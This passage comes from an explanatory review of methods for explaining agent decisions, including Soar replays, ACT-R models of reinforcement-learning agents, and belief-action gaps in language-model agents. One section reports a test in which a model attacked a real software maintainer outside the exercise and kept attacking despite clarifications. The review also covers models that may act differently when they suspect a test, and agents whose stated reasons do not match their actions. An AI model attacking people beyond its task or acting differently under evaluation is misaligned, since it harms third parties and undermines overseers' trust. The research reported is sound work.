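Some decisions depend on the absence of an entry, such as one stating that the lift works. Removing entries one by one will never reveal this dependence, because the relevant entry isn't there to remove. Johnson reports that Debrief may also miss such causes, because Soar's chunking can't always trace back through a condition that something be absent. The remedy is to store an explicit value such as "unknown", which the experimenter can then change.

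Deleting an attribute is also different from changing its value. To find out whether the robot would have taken the ramp with its battery at 40%, a researcher has to set the battery reading to 40%. Deleting the reading tests how the robot behaves without one, and the robot may fail. Debrief has to distinguish impasses that belong to the pilot's normal reasoning from those that arise because the experiment left the situation incomplete.

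Beliefs that depend on one another are also difficult to change separately. In the example mission, the pilot believes that the rules of engagement allow an attack partly because it has identified the aircraft as hostile. If an experimenter removes the identification but leaves the permission, the pilot holds a combination of beliefs that its ordinary reasoning would not have produced. If only the permission is removed, the pilot may immediately infer it again from the remaining evidence. Debrief checks for attributes that reappear like this. The experimenter still has to decide whether to test the belief or the evidence behind it, since the two experiments can give different results.

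Finally, an experiment can only change attributes that someone has listed. Debrief, for example, needs a specification of the attributes relevant to explanation. If the specification for the old-map robot included its beliefs but not its floor plan, the replays would correctly rule out the belief about the lift but identify no cause.

### Replaying a language model's decision

To replay a decision, researchers need a past situation they can restore and alter, but they don't need readable rules. For a language-model agent, most of that situation is text. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a replay study of this kind, after a model attacked real people during one of its tests.

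The test was a cybersecurity exercise in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and the safeguards that normally limit its use for hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it attacked the maintainer of an unrelated software project. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

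During the attack, the model referred to its targets as "personas". This suggests that it may have attacked the maintainer because it believed the maintainer was a fictional character in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether the attack depended on the information behind that belief.

Like Codex, the program running the model condensed long conversations into summaries, and the model continued from those. The investigators took a summary from just before a decisive step in the attack. They replaced wording that misdescribed real people as simulated, and started from this more neutral version. Then they added between zero and 16 clarifications, in steps of two. Some made clear that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, that the model was on the live internet and that its actions would have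 real consequences. Others removed details that the model had cited as signs of a staged target. One stated that the attack wouldn't help the model obtain the data.

The model then continued the task for up to 50 turns. As in Debrief's pilot, the investigators isolated it from the outside world, and a simulator without internet access supplied realistic results for its tool calls. They ran each of ten models 25 times at each of the nine levels, for 225 runs per model.

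The clarifications did not change how often Mythos 5 continued the attack, although they did change its answers to direct questions about the maintainer. With all 16 in place, it continued in all 25 runs. The investigators then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, and it continued in three of 25 runs.

This is strong evidence against the idea that Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had known the facts. Removing one misleading detail might have had no effect if another was enough to keep the attack going. The investigators avoided this problem, at least among these 16 items, by changing them all together as well as in smaller groups. If any one of the misleading details had been enough to sustain the attack, removing all of them should have stopped it.

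However, the summary's ranked list of next steps may have been enough, since it still included continuing the attack even after every clarification was added. The summary therefore described continuing the attack as pointless while also listing it as a next step, much as the altered mission leaves Debrief's pilot with permission to attack but no hostile aircraft. A model that had actually learned these facts earlier might have written a different plan. Replays that kept the clarifications but removed the list would show how much the list contributed.

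The replays began after the model had chosen its target and prepared the attack, so they can help explain why it continued, but they provide little evidence about why it targeted the maintainer or why 34 of the original 43 runs involved no such actions. To study those questions, investigators would have to replay the task from earlier points and find where the runs diverge.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises the replay. Debrief marks its copied situation as a simulation, but the mark only switches on the monitoring rules. It would affect the pilot's own rules only if they tested for it. A language model can notice inconsistencies in made-up tool results without any such mark. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis because it so often treated its surroundings as simulated. In only 9% of runs, Mythos 5 reasoned about whether the tool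 results were simulated, so this probably doesn't explain its behaviour. Of the seven models in the main comparison, only Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack. The researchers think this may be partly because it more often suspected a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend). If so, its restraint in the replays is weaker evidence of what it would do in ordinary use.

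The study identifies which information in the prompt affected the model's behaviour, but not how the network turned that information into a decision. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. They call their evidence for this relatively indirect because they had no access to the training details.

### Why one run per condition is not enough

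If a Soar agent's rules and preferences determine a choice, it will make the same choice whenever the situation is the same, so one replay per condition is enough. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, and a different word early on can lead to a different action 20 turns later. Researchers therefore have to replay each condition several times and measure how often the model makes a given choice.

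Suppose researchers replay a decision 100 times unchanged and 100 times with one belief removed, and the model makes the original choice 40 times in the first set and 35 times in the second. It is tempting to conclude that the belief mattered a little. The standard error of the difference between two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, with *n* runs each, is

√( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* )

which here comes to about 6.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is roughly twice that on either side of the observed difference of 5 points. Removing the belief could have lowered the rate by as much as 18 points, had no effect, or raised it by 8. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 40% to 35%, the researchers would need about 1,500 runs per condition. Doing this for every subset of ten factors would take more than 1.5 million runs.

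Large effects need far fewer runs. A result of 25 out of 25 runs with the 16 clarifications is consistent with a true rate of about 86% to 100%, and a result of 3 out of 25 is consistent with a rate of about 3% to 31%. These ranges are far apart, so the explicit prohibition clearly made a difference. But 25 runs could easily fail to show the effect of a clarification that lowered the rate from 100% to 95%. The study also could not rank the clarifications for models that responded to some of them, because 16 clarifications have 65,535 non-empty subsets and each model had only 200 runs with any clarifications, spread over random selections.

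Debrief's check that the original choice recurs also becomes a measurement of how often it recurs. If a model repeats the original action in only 5% of unchanged replays, there is a 28% chance that the action will not appear in 25 altered replays, even if the alteration has no effect. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that the alteration prevented the action. Researchers should run the unchanged condition as many times as the altered one and report both rates.

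Researchers also have to decide what counts as the same choice. Järviniemi and colleagues used another language model to sort the runs into five categories, which they reduced to two. "Continuing" covered completing a harmful action, attempting one or preparing for one. Even when the models didn't continue, they typically left their earlier actions against the maintainer in place. A stricter definition of stopping that required the model to undo those actions would have given different rates.

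Replaying one decision doesn't show how often a model behaves this way elsewhere, so the investigators also built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model could attack someone outside its exercise. Mythos 5 carried an attack through to the final stage in 60% of 500 runs, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% of 200 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7% of 500. The gap between Mythos 5 and the other two is too large to be due to chance, but the gap between 8% and 7% could easily be. Opus 4.8 also reached the limit on how much text it could process in 153 of its 200 runs, so its rate might have been higher without that limit. And because each model ran the same 100 scenarios more than once, 500 runs provide less information than 500 different scenarios would.

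## Using cognitive models to study artificial decisions

Replays can show which facts a decision depended on, but not how the agent got from those facts to its choice. Psychologists have the same problem with people. Some respond by writing a program that decides by an explicit process, giving it the same tasks as people and comparing the choices. A cognitive architecture such as Soar or ACT-R supplies the fixed part of the program, so the modeller adds only knowledge about the task.

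Researchers can use these architectures to study artificial agents in two ways. They can run the agent itself on the architecture, as Debrief's pilot ran on Soar, so that the rules they read are the ones the agent uses to make decisions. They can also use the architecture to run a model of another agent, such as a neural network that plays a game. In that case, they can read the model's process, but they need further evidence before they attribute it to the network.

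### One architecture for many tasks

The argument for treating an architecture as a theory comes from Allen Newell, one of Soar's creators. *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (Newell, 1973) listed 59 phenomena that experimental psychologists were investigating and 24 either-or questions they hoped to settle, such as whether the mind works serially or in parallel. Newell complained that the answers did not combine into a larger understanding. For example, when people hear one series of items in the left ear and another in the right, they find it easier to report one ear at a time than to report the items in pairs. Over 18 years, psychologists had written hundreds of papers on whether switching between ears caused this effect. A new article then explained it by how long each item had to stay in memory, and Newell was confident that this would not settle the issue either.

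People can do the same task by different methods, so Newell told experimenters to find out which method a subject is using and never to average over methods. Suppose each person learns a word pair all at once, but on different trials. The average score rises smoothly, and a psychologist who sees only the average will conclude that people learn gradually. It is easy to make the same mistake with replays of a language model. If the model takes the ramp in 40% of replays, it may be checking the lift in those runs and never checking it in the others, in which case the 40% describes neither method.

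Newell also objected that psychologists' flow diagrams left out the control structure, which determines what the mind does next. Without it, a theorist can always rearrange the steps to fit a new result. He suggested three remedies: models complete enough to perform the task, a coordinated study of one complex task such as chess, and a single program that performs many different experimental tasks.

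Newell's 1990 book, *Unified Theories of Cognition*, pursued the third remedy with Soar. According to *Précis of Unified theories of cognition* (Newell, 1992), the book applies the same architecture to quick responses, typing, memory, logic puzzles, understanding sentences and children's development, with varying depth and success. It presents Soar as an example of a unified theory and calls for others. The range of tasks matters because an author can adjust a model of a single task until it fits. If the same memories and decision cycle must also explain typing speeds and syllogisms, a change that improves one fit may worsen another.

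Soar and ACT-R have become similar. Laird finds that both have working memory, procedural memory, a declarative memory for facts and experiences, and modules for perception and movement. Learning can change what the memories contain but not how they connect. Neither has a separate module for planning or language, which have to emerge from long sequences of small steps, each taking about 50 milliseconds in models of people.

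Soar and ACT-R differ most in working memory. Soar's can grow without limit, while ACT-R's is a fixed set of buffers that each hold one record. ACT-R models therefore have to keep fetching information from declarative memory, much as people do, which makes retrieval central to explaining their choices. Jilk, Lebiere and colleagues joined ACT-R to Leabra, a neural architecture, because they think models at a single level of abstraction miss too much of behaviour.

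### How ACT-R weighs its memories

A record in ACT-R's declarative memory is called a chunk (it has nothing to do with chunking in Soar). Each one has an activation, a number that reflects how useful it is likely to be now. The main part of it, base-level activation, depends on how often and how recently the model has used the record:

*B*ᵢ = ln( Σⱼ *t*ⱼ⁻ᵈ )

Here *t*ⱼ is the time since the *j*th use, and *d*, usually 0.5, sets how fast memories fade. A record that the model used one hour ago and four hours ago has an activation of ln(1 + 0.5), or about 0.41. A record that it used only once, 16 hours ago, has an activation of ln(0.25), or about −1.39. ACT-R also adds some random noise and a boost for records associated with the current focus of attention.

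The model then compares each record with the present situation. Similarity runs from 0 for a perfect match down to −1, so a poor match lowers the total:

*M*ᵢ = *A*ᵢ + *MP* × Σₖ Sim(*f*ₖ, *v*ᵢₖ)

*A*ᵢ is the activation so far, *f*ₖ is a feature of the present situation, *v*ᵢₖ is the same feature in the record, and *MP* sets how heavily mismatches count. The totals determine the probability of retrieving each record:

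*P*ᵢ = exp(*M*ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*M*ⱼ/τ)

The temperature τ controls how strongly the best match dominates. A model can retrieve one record, or it can blend the outcomes *o*ᵢ stored in all of them, weighted by these probabilities:

*V* = Σᵢ *P*ᵢ × *o*ᵢ

Suppose an ACT-R model of the delivery robot has two trips by lift in memory. One took ten minutes and has a total activation of 1.0, and the other took two minutes and has an activation of 0.5. At a temperature of 0.5, the exponentials are e² and e¹, or about 7.39 and 2.72, which give weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. The blended estimate is 0.73 × 10 + 0.27 × 2, or about 7.85 minutes. If the ramp takes six minutes, the model chooses the ramp. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises the estimate to about 9.95 minutes, because the more active memory gets nearly all the weight. At a temperature of 5, the two memories get almost equal weight and the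 estimate falls to about 6.2 minutes.

A researcher can read directly from these numbers that the slow trip was easier to recall, which explains the ramp. Soar's learned values of 0.81 and 0.74 did not show this because they had already merged the individual trips.

### A model of an agent that plays StarCraft II

Somers, Mitsopoulos and colleagues, in *Explaining Decisions of a Deep Reinforcement Learner with a Cognitive Architecture*, applied this approach to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to play a small game within StarCraft II. The network moves a soldier to one of two beacons. The orange beacon is worth more than the green one, and touching either ends the round. The network always clicks on the most valuable beacon in view. This works unless the green beacon lies directly between the soldier and the orange one, in which case the soldier walks into the green beacon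 and collects the smaller reward.

An expert would go around. The network might not know how to, or it might not distinguish a blocked path from a clear one. To find out which, Somers and colleagues built the model in four steps:

1. They let the network play 50 games and stored up to ten moments from each kind of scene as ACT-R records. Each record stated whether a green beacon was present, whether an orange one was, and whether the path was blocked. It also contained 256 numbers, the activity of one layer of the network at that moment.
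2. They labelled each record with the action an expert would choose: green, orange or around. These labels deliberately ignored what the network did.
3. In a new scene, the model looked for the record whose 256 numbers were closest to the network's current activity, disregarding the descriptions, and predicted that record's action.
4. It stored a new record that combined the description of the current scene with the retrieved action.

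If the network's activity distinguishes blocked paths from clear ones, the model should find a blocked record in a blocked scene and wrongly predict that the network will go around. If it doesn't, the model should mix the two kinds of scene up. Over 100 runs, these were the predictions:

| Scene | What the network did | Model predicted this | Model predicted "around" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green only | Chose green | 99.95% | 0.02% |
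| Orange only | Chose orange | about 89% | 8% |
| Both, path clear | Chose orange | 49% | 51% |
| Both, path blocked | Chose orange | 36% | 64% |

The model correctly predicted 70% of actions overall, a poor score given that the rule "it clicks on the most valuable beacon" would have predicted all of them. Somers and colleagues were more interested in where the model failed than in how often. The model performed well with one beacon and close to chance with two, which suggests that the network does not represent the expert's distinction between blocked and clear paths. They checked this with t-SNE, which draws similar patterns of activity close together on a two-dimensional map. The map had three clusters, one for each single beacon and one for both, and the blocked and clear scenes overlapped completely.

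The table is slightly inconsistent with the map. If the activity were the same in blocked and clear scenes, the model would have predicted "around" equally often in both, but it did so in 64% of one and 51% of the other, over roughly 25,000 scenes of all kinds. The layer probably contains a little information about the obstruction that the network may not use, much as the old-map robot has a belief about the lift that its planner never reads.

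The choice of layer is a bigger problem. Somers and colleagues examined the layer that selects the type of action, such as clicking. A separate branch of the network selects where to click, and the difference between going straight and going around would matter there. Finding no clear sign of blocked paths in the layer they examined doesn't show that there is none in the other branch. The study is good evidence that one layer does not organise scenes as an expert would, but weaker evidence about why the soldier walks into the green beacon.

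### Ranking the features behind a choice

A second study asked which features of a scene influenced the choice. Somers, Mitsopoulos and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive-Level Salience for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, define a feature's salience as the rate at which the blended value changes when the feature changes slightly. Because blending is a formula, they can calculate this without rerunning anything. For a weighted average, it works out as

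(*MP*/τ) × Σᵢ *P*ᵢ *o*ᵢ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)

where *s*ᵢ is how fast record *i* becomes more similar to the present as the feature increases, and *s̄* is the weighted average of these rates.

Suppose the robot's ten-minute trip began in a full lobby (crowding 1), its two-minute trip began in an empty one (crowding 0), and the lobby is now half full. With *MP* at 0.5, the salience of crowding is about 3.1 minutes per unit, so raising the crowding by 0.1 would lengthen the estimate from 7.85 to about 8.15 minutes. If both parcels were blue, their colour would have a salience of zero, because changing it would reduce both memories' match to the present by the same amount.

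For StarCraft, Somers and colleagues used 20 recorded scenes, this time labelled with the network's own actions. In a blocked scene, the model correctly predicted a click on the orange beacon, whose presence had by far the most influence on the prediction. The green beacon had a small negative influence and "blocking" a larger negative one. They conclude from this ranking and the absence of detours that the network has no concept of blocking.

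The negative influence of "blocking" seems inconsistent with that conclusion. If the network ignores obstructions, it should choose the orange beacon just as often when the path is blocked, so the influence should be close to zero. The discrepancy may arise because a scene can be blocked only if both beacons are present. The data therefore don't include every combination of the three features, which makes it hard to separate their effects in the model. Whatever the cause, the ranking shows how strongly each feature influences the model's output and is only indirect evidence of its influence on the network.

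Salience is more convincing in another of their examples, a drone that carries supplies to lost hikers. They invented a faulty loading program that always packs food and a radio and never packs water. When a hiker doesn't need water, the model predicts that the drone will carry none, which looks like correct behaviour. The salience shows the fault, because none of the hiker's needs affects whether the drone carries water. This inference is safe only because the data covered all 16 combinations of needs. If no hiker in the data had needed water, the salience would have been zero even for a program that worked.

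The same method can compare an agent with a person. Mitsopoulos, Somers and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive Architectures for Introspecting Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built a game on a ten-by-ten grid in which a predator guards a goal. They recorded 500 rounds by a trained network and 500 by a human expert, and fitted one ACT-R model to each. The models predicted about 85% of the network's moves and 75% of the human's in rounds held back for testing. Both players had learned to wait two squares from the predator until it left the goal to attack, but the human approached it head on, while the network tended to stand at a diagonal. In the ACT-R model of the network, the angle to the goal mattered most on the move before the wait, and the distance to the predator mattered most for the wait itself.

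This is a sensible explanation of the trick in terms a player would use. The comparison with people is less secure, because the human data came from the paper's own authors. Mitsopoulos, Somers and colleagues (2021) argue in *Toward a Psychology of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Cognitive Architecture* that modelling both players this way lets researchers compare them on common ground and see where their decisions diverge.

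### Treating the machine as an experimental subject

Researchers can also study an opaque system without building a model of it. In *Artificial cognition*, Taylor and Taylor (2020) point out that psychologists have spent 150 years working out mental processes they cannot observe, and propose using psychologists' methods on neural networks. Researchers would document a behaviour, run experiments that could disprove its suspected cause, and find the conditions under which it stops. Finally, they would change the machine and see whether its behaviour changes as predicted, which psychologists can rarely do with people.

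They are wary of the evidence that salience provides. When features tend to occur together, many causes could produce the same ranking. An experiment on PilotNet, a network that steers a car from camera images, shows how to test a ranking. Its developers used a method to identify the pixels that mattered, which were mostly the outlines of the road. They shifted only those pixels, then only the others, then the whole image. Shifting the important pixels changed the steering about as much as shifting everything, while shifting the rest changed it very little. The StarCraft ranking has not been tested this way. One test would be to move the green beacon in and out of the soldier's path, leave the rest of the scene alone, and measure how the network's probability of clicking on orange changes.

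Other experiments put two possible causes of a decision in conflict. Geirhos and colleagues made pictures with the shape of one thing and the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People mostly saw a cat, while image-recognition networks mostly classified it as an elephant. Networks retrained on such pictures relied more on shape, so the preference for texture came from the usual training images rather than the networks' design.

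Response times can also reveal something about how a network reaches a decision. Some networks stop early when a shallow layer has already determined the answer. Taylor and Taylor report that one such network took longer on objects that did not belong in their surroundings. They inferred, without inspecting the network's internals, that it needed its deeper layers for those objects.

These are careful experiments, but "Shape or texture?" is the kind of either-or question that Newell listed. Taylor and Taylor also describe a study by Ritter and colleagues, in which a network learning new objects went by shape more than colour. The other experiment found a preference against shape. The two results don't contradict each other, because the alternatives, the tasks and the networks all differed. But nothing connects them either, and neither lets us predict what a third network would do with a picture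 in which shape, colour and texture all disagree. A model that had to reproduce both experiments would have to make that prediction.

### Predicting what a system will learn

Taylor and Taylor start with a finished system. Under the proposal for *inherently interpretable architectures*, researchers would instead start with an architecture small enough to understand completely and enlarge it slightly. Before training it, they would predict what it will learn and how quickly, given its data, objective and training time. If the prediction failed, they would return to the theory before enlarging the architecture again. They would take smaller steps as the system approached human ability.

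The architecture would have separate modules for separate functions and compute with structures that people can read, such as graphs, so that no second AI system has to translate them. *The Prop-room and Stage Cognitive Architecture* describes a more concrete design of this kind. The design stores its models of the world as hypergraphs, in which one link can join several items. Its perception would be hand-built at first, and neural networks would take over later.

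The delivery robot provides an example of a useful prediction. Suppose it has stored ten lift trips of two minutes each, and the lift then slows to ten minutes per trip. The ramp takes six. If the robot weights its memories equally, its estimate for the lift reaches exactly six minutes after ten slow trips, and it should switch to the ramp after the eleventh. If it switched after three, the researcher would know that the assumption of equal weights was wrong, perhaps because recent trips count for more. The vaguer prediction that the robot will eventually learn to avoid a slow lift would be true in both cases, so it could not test that assumption.

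The proposal has an advantage over fitting a model afterwards, because nobody can adjust a prediction once the result is in. But one of its contributors expects much of the predictive power to come from understanding the training data, so a readable architecture would not be enough by itself. Success with small systems is also only a limited guide to large ones, which may learn things that nobody could have predicted from the small ones. Explicit structure may also make a system somewhat less capable.

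Some people who want readable systems don't plan to start small. *Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo, 2024), a company essay updated in March 2026, presents Steerling-8B, a language model that Guide Labs designed from the start so that people can inspect its concepts and trace its outputs to training data. Steerling-8B could be a good subject for this kind of test, but being able to inspect a concept is different from having predicted that the model would learn it.

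### Different processes, same behaviour

A model can match an agent's every choice and still work differently inside. John Anderson, the psychologist who later developed ACT-R, made this argument about mental images in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978). Some psychologists held that people store images in a picture-like form, and others that they store them as abstract statements. Anderson replied that nobody can test a claim about how the mind stores information without also specifying the processes that use it. A theorist who changes the storage can usually change the processes to compensate, so that both theories predict the same behaviour. Anderson thought that simplicity and efficiency might narrow the choice, but that only decisive physiological data could show whether images are stored as pictures or statements.

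Two versions of the lift-checking robot take the same routes in every situation but record a broken lift differently. One stores "lift broken" and excludes the lift whenever it plans a route. The other stores a list of usable routes and deletes those through the lift when a fault report arrives. Their behaviour is identical, so replaying fault reports cannot distinguish them. The difference doesn't affect predictions of where the robot will go, but a developer who wants to correct a false fault report by hand needs to know whether to edit the "lift broken" entry or the list of routes.

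Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, objected that Anderson's proof did not support such a broad conclusion because it assumed that each state of one theory corresponds to exactly one state of the other, which need not be true. Different ways of storing information can also lead to real differences in performance. Making a theory of abstract statements fit the data on images does not make it as credible as a theory that stores images. Newell had already suggested where to look for differences. He compared working out the mind's control structure to working out a computer's machine language from the outputs of its programs, but each candidate structure implies different processing times and memory loads, which should show up over a large and varied set of tasks. The second robot, for instance, should plan faster because it has already removed the broken routes.

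Anderson made an exception for physiological data, and researchers with access to an artificial network have the equivalent, because they can read and change every number in every layer. The StarCraft model used some of these data, so researchers could learn more about the network from it than from the rule about the most valuable beacon, even though the rule predicted better. The next step would be to alter the activity that supposedly represents a beacon and see whether the click moves. Outside researchers who see only a commercial model's outputs and a summary of its reasoning still face Anderson's problem, much as psychologists did in 1978.

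### Details that are no part of the theory

To run, a program must specify details that the theory it implements may leave open. Cooper and Shallice, in *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition* (1995), call this the problem of irrelevant specification. When a program's behaviour matches people's, the match may be due to the theory or to a decision the programmer made for convenience. They also conclude that Soar was poorly specified as a psychological theory and did not do well in empirical tests.

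Building the StarCraft model involved many of these decisions. Somers and colleagues stored at most ten records of each kind in the first study and 20 in total in the second. They also switched from retrieving a single record to blending. The first paper describes the similarity between patterns of activity as Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two points. The second uses the cosine, which compares directions and ignores size, and describes the first study as having used it too. The coin-toss result might depend on which measure they used, though no theory about the network does.

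The simplest remedy is to vary such details and check which conclusions still hold. If the model confuses blocked and clear paths with five records or 50, and with either measure, the confusion probably comes from the network's activity. If the confusion disappears with the cosine, the modelling produced it. Modellers can also state in advance which parts of the program they are prepared to defend.

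This objection is much weaker when the architecture runs the agent itself. In a model of human thought, the order in which a programmer typed two rules is an implementation detail that researchers can ignore. But that order caused the BDI robot in the lobby to take the lift, so an explanation of the robot's choice has to include it.

Newell's essay describes a stricter method for modeling other agents. Donald Dansereau built a model of how people multiply numbers such as 17 × 638 in their heads. It had at least six adjustable quantities, including the time needed to move a number between memories. Dansereau measured these in separate small experiments instead of choosing the values that best fitted the multiplication times, so the model could fail to predict those times. Somers and colleagues could do something similar by using the beacon game to set the similarity measure, the temperature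 and the number of records, then keeping them fixed for a different game and a different network.

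## Language-model agents that write down beliefs and plans

Suppose that a language model now runs the delivery robot. The surrounding program keeps a memory, a list of beliefs and a plan as text, and copies all of it into every prompt. One morning the prompt includes these lines:

```
memory   the lift stuck for 20 minutes last Tuesday
belief   the lift is broken (maintenance feed, 08:10)
plan     take the corridor, then hand over the parcel
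```

The model requests `drive_to` with the corridor as the destination. A researcher can read all three lines, see when the agent wrote them and confirm that they were in the prompt, so the records are as readable as a BDI agent's. Unlike the lift-checking robot, however, this one has no code that looks up the belief and excludes the lift, so the researcher can't read how the records led to the action. The network may have chosen the corridor because of the belief, the memory, the plan or a general habit of avoiding lifts learned in training.

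Researchers can at least test whether a model behaves as though it had a belief. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to do this for decisions that depend on an unknown yes-or-no fact. Researchers give the model many different prompts about each case. For the robot, the prompts might ask which route it would take, whether it would warn a colleague and how long a trip by lift would last. Researchers then try to fit one number per case to represent the model's belief. If the model acts as if it holds a belief, that number should predict all its answers reasonably well. If no single number fits the answers, calling the line in the file a belief will mislead people about what the robot does next.

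### Acting against a written belief

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model gpt-oss-20b navigate a small text grid to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. At each step the model reasoned in writing and then chose left, right, up or down. The researchers also asked it factual questions about the same positions, such as whether the next cell in a given direction was a wall. They describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked but still chose to go that way, so it did not move.

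The questions and the moves came from separate runs, so the model may have noticed the wall only when someone asked about it. A poker experiment removes this doubt, because the belief, the rule and the decision all appear in one reply. Yufeng Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, told Claude Haiku 4.5 to write four labelled lines before each action. In one reply they contained the following:

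| Line | Content |
|---|---|
| Equity (estimated chance of winning) | 0.42 |
| Pot odds (the chance of winning at which matching the bet breaks even) | 0.167 |
| Rule | Fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, otherwise call |
| Decision | Call |

The threshold for raising is 0.167 + 0.05, or 0.217, and 0.42 is well above it, so by its own rule the model should have raised. It called instead, and explained that its hand was only marginal against several opponents. A BDI interpreter with the same rule would have had to raise, because the interpreter itself compares the numbers and acts on the result.

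A common error for Haiku was to estimate its chances well enough and then break the rule it had just written. Wang compared its decisions with those of a simple reference rule and could analyse 653 that differed. A third of them, 218, were errors of this kind, and most of the others came from bad estimates or close calls. For another model, DeepSeek-Reasoner, broken rules made up only 8% of the errors. All but one of Haiku's 218 were too cautious, whereas arithmetic mistakes would have gone in both directions. When Wang told Haiku to apply its rule mechanically, it broke the rule in 6.8% of decisions instead of 13.9%. Something other than the written rule evidently also influenced Haiku's choices and made them more cautious.

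The three models nearly always carried out the decision they announced. Their actions differed from the labelled decision in only 0.7% to 1.8% of cases. When software extracted the decision from ordinary prose instead, the apparent mismatch rose to 22% to 26% for the two models where this was possible. The software often picked an option that the model had mentioned and then rejected. Anyone comparing an agent's words with its actions should therefore have it state the decision in a fixed format.

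An agent's written records can also lack information that its network contains. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that a simple statistical probe could detect from a model's internal activity whether a task needed a tool, even when the model then acted as if no tool was needed.

### Three records of the same game

TriEx is a system for logging what an agent says about itself, what it believes about others and what outsiders make of both. To try it out, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TriEx*, seated six language models at poker tables with one another and with five programs that had fixed playing styles. The models were GPT-4.1-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Grok-3-mini, Qwen3-32B and Llama 4 Maverick, all from 2025. For each decision the system stores three things:

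- a short explanation that the agent writes before it acts, with a machine-readable statement of the action and the considerations behind it;
- the agent's numerical estimates of its opponents' traits, such as aggressiveness and tolerance of risk, which it updates after each hand and sees again when it next decides;
- an audit by other language models and by a fixed set of rules, which compares these records with the action and with facts such as the pot odds.

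The auditors sorted explanations into faithful, uncertain and "rationalized". An explanation was rationalized if it contradicted the facts or the action, gave an implausible justification, or left out a belief that mattered. These are the results for 2,427 decisions:

| Stage of the hand | Decisions | Rationalized, according to language models | Rationalized, according to the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
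| Before any shared cards | 1,533 | 31% | 15% |
| Three shared cards | 411 | 61% | 27% |
| Four shared cards | 291 | 64% | 33% |
| Five shared cards | 192 | 65% | 39% |
| All | 2,427 | 43% | 21% |

The outside auditors disagreed with the agent's account in between a fifth and two fifths of decisions, and more often when there was more to think about. These figures don't conflict with the mismatch of under 2% in the other poker study, because that study compared only the announced decision with the action, while TriEx's auditors judged whether the reasons made sense.

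A stated reason can make sense without being the real one. The old-map robot would pass this audit, because its belief was true and its route fitted the belief. The rules have a different weakness, which is that they may have penalised bold play as much as poor explanation. They flagged all 278 actions that TriEx classed as high-risk, and these made up more than half of everything they flagged. The two audits ranked decisions similarly when the language models' scores were combined (a correlation of 0.78), but each model's individual scores correlated only weakly with the rules (0.29 to 0.39).

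The estimates of opponents are closer to what this field usually means by a belief. The models soon agreed about which of the fixed-style players were aggressive, but they differed over which ones tolerated risk, although they had watched the same betting. To find out whether the estimates affected play, Wang and colleagues edited one at a time and replayed the decision. They changed an estimate *p*, which lies between 0 and 1, to

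*p*′ = σ( logit(*p*) + *δ* )

where logit(*p*) is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), σ reverses that function, and *δ* is 2.5 or −2.5. An estimate of 0.5 becomes 0.92 or 0.08. These are large edits, and about a quarter of the actions changed.

However, the actions also changed when nobody edited anything. For aggressiveness, an average of 25.3% of actions changed with edited estimates and 24.6% with the originals, across the six models and both directions. Wang and colleagues reply that random variation has no preferred direction, whereas about 89% of the results with edited estimates fitted the direction they expected. The average shifts make this hard to accept. DeepSeek-V3.2 folded about five percentage points less often whether its opponents looked more aggressive or less aggressive. The estimates may have influenced play somewhat, but this experiment is weak evidence that they did.

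### Checking beliefs before the agent acts

If an agent may act on a bad belief, one remedy is to check the belief first. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Before You Commit*, built a system called SAVER that does this in five steps:

1. The model works through a question in four different styles, for example starting from assumptions or starting from evidence.
2. The system picks two of the results whose reasoning differs in structure.
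3. An auditor looks for six kinds of fault, including missing assumptions, circular arguments and conclusions without support. It marks the faulty step and states what would count as a repair.
4. The model rewrites only that step, and the audit runs again, for up to ten rounds.
5. The agent stores or acts on the belief that comes out best.

In one example, the model guessed that an arena seated 3,700 people because the number was probably between 3,500 and 4,000. The auditor rejected the guess, and the model had to find a sentence that gave the exact number.

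Yuan and colleagues tested SAVER with three small models. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, one model's reasoning had no detected faults 25% of the time with ordinary chain of thought and 81% of the time with SAVER. Some of this gain is unsurprising, since the researchers used the same auditing procedure to guide the repairs and grade the results, and the auditor was itself a language model.

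With SAVER, 43.7% of the model's answers matched the correct answer exactly. When the researchers switched off the repairs, 44.0% did, although only 34% of the reasoning passed the audit. Repairing the reasoning made almost no difference to how often the model was right. Perhaps the faults were minor, or perhaps the model reached many of its answers by some route other than the steps it wrote down. Yuan and colleagues call a step faithful if the evidence supports it, but a step can meet that standard even if it played no part in producing the answer.

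Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, argue for keeping a fuller record of each belief and of every change to it. By "belief" they mean a commitment, based on evidence, that guides later action, and they make no claim about whether models believe things as people do. A belief has five parts:

*b* = (*v*, *u*, *e*, *s*, *r*)

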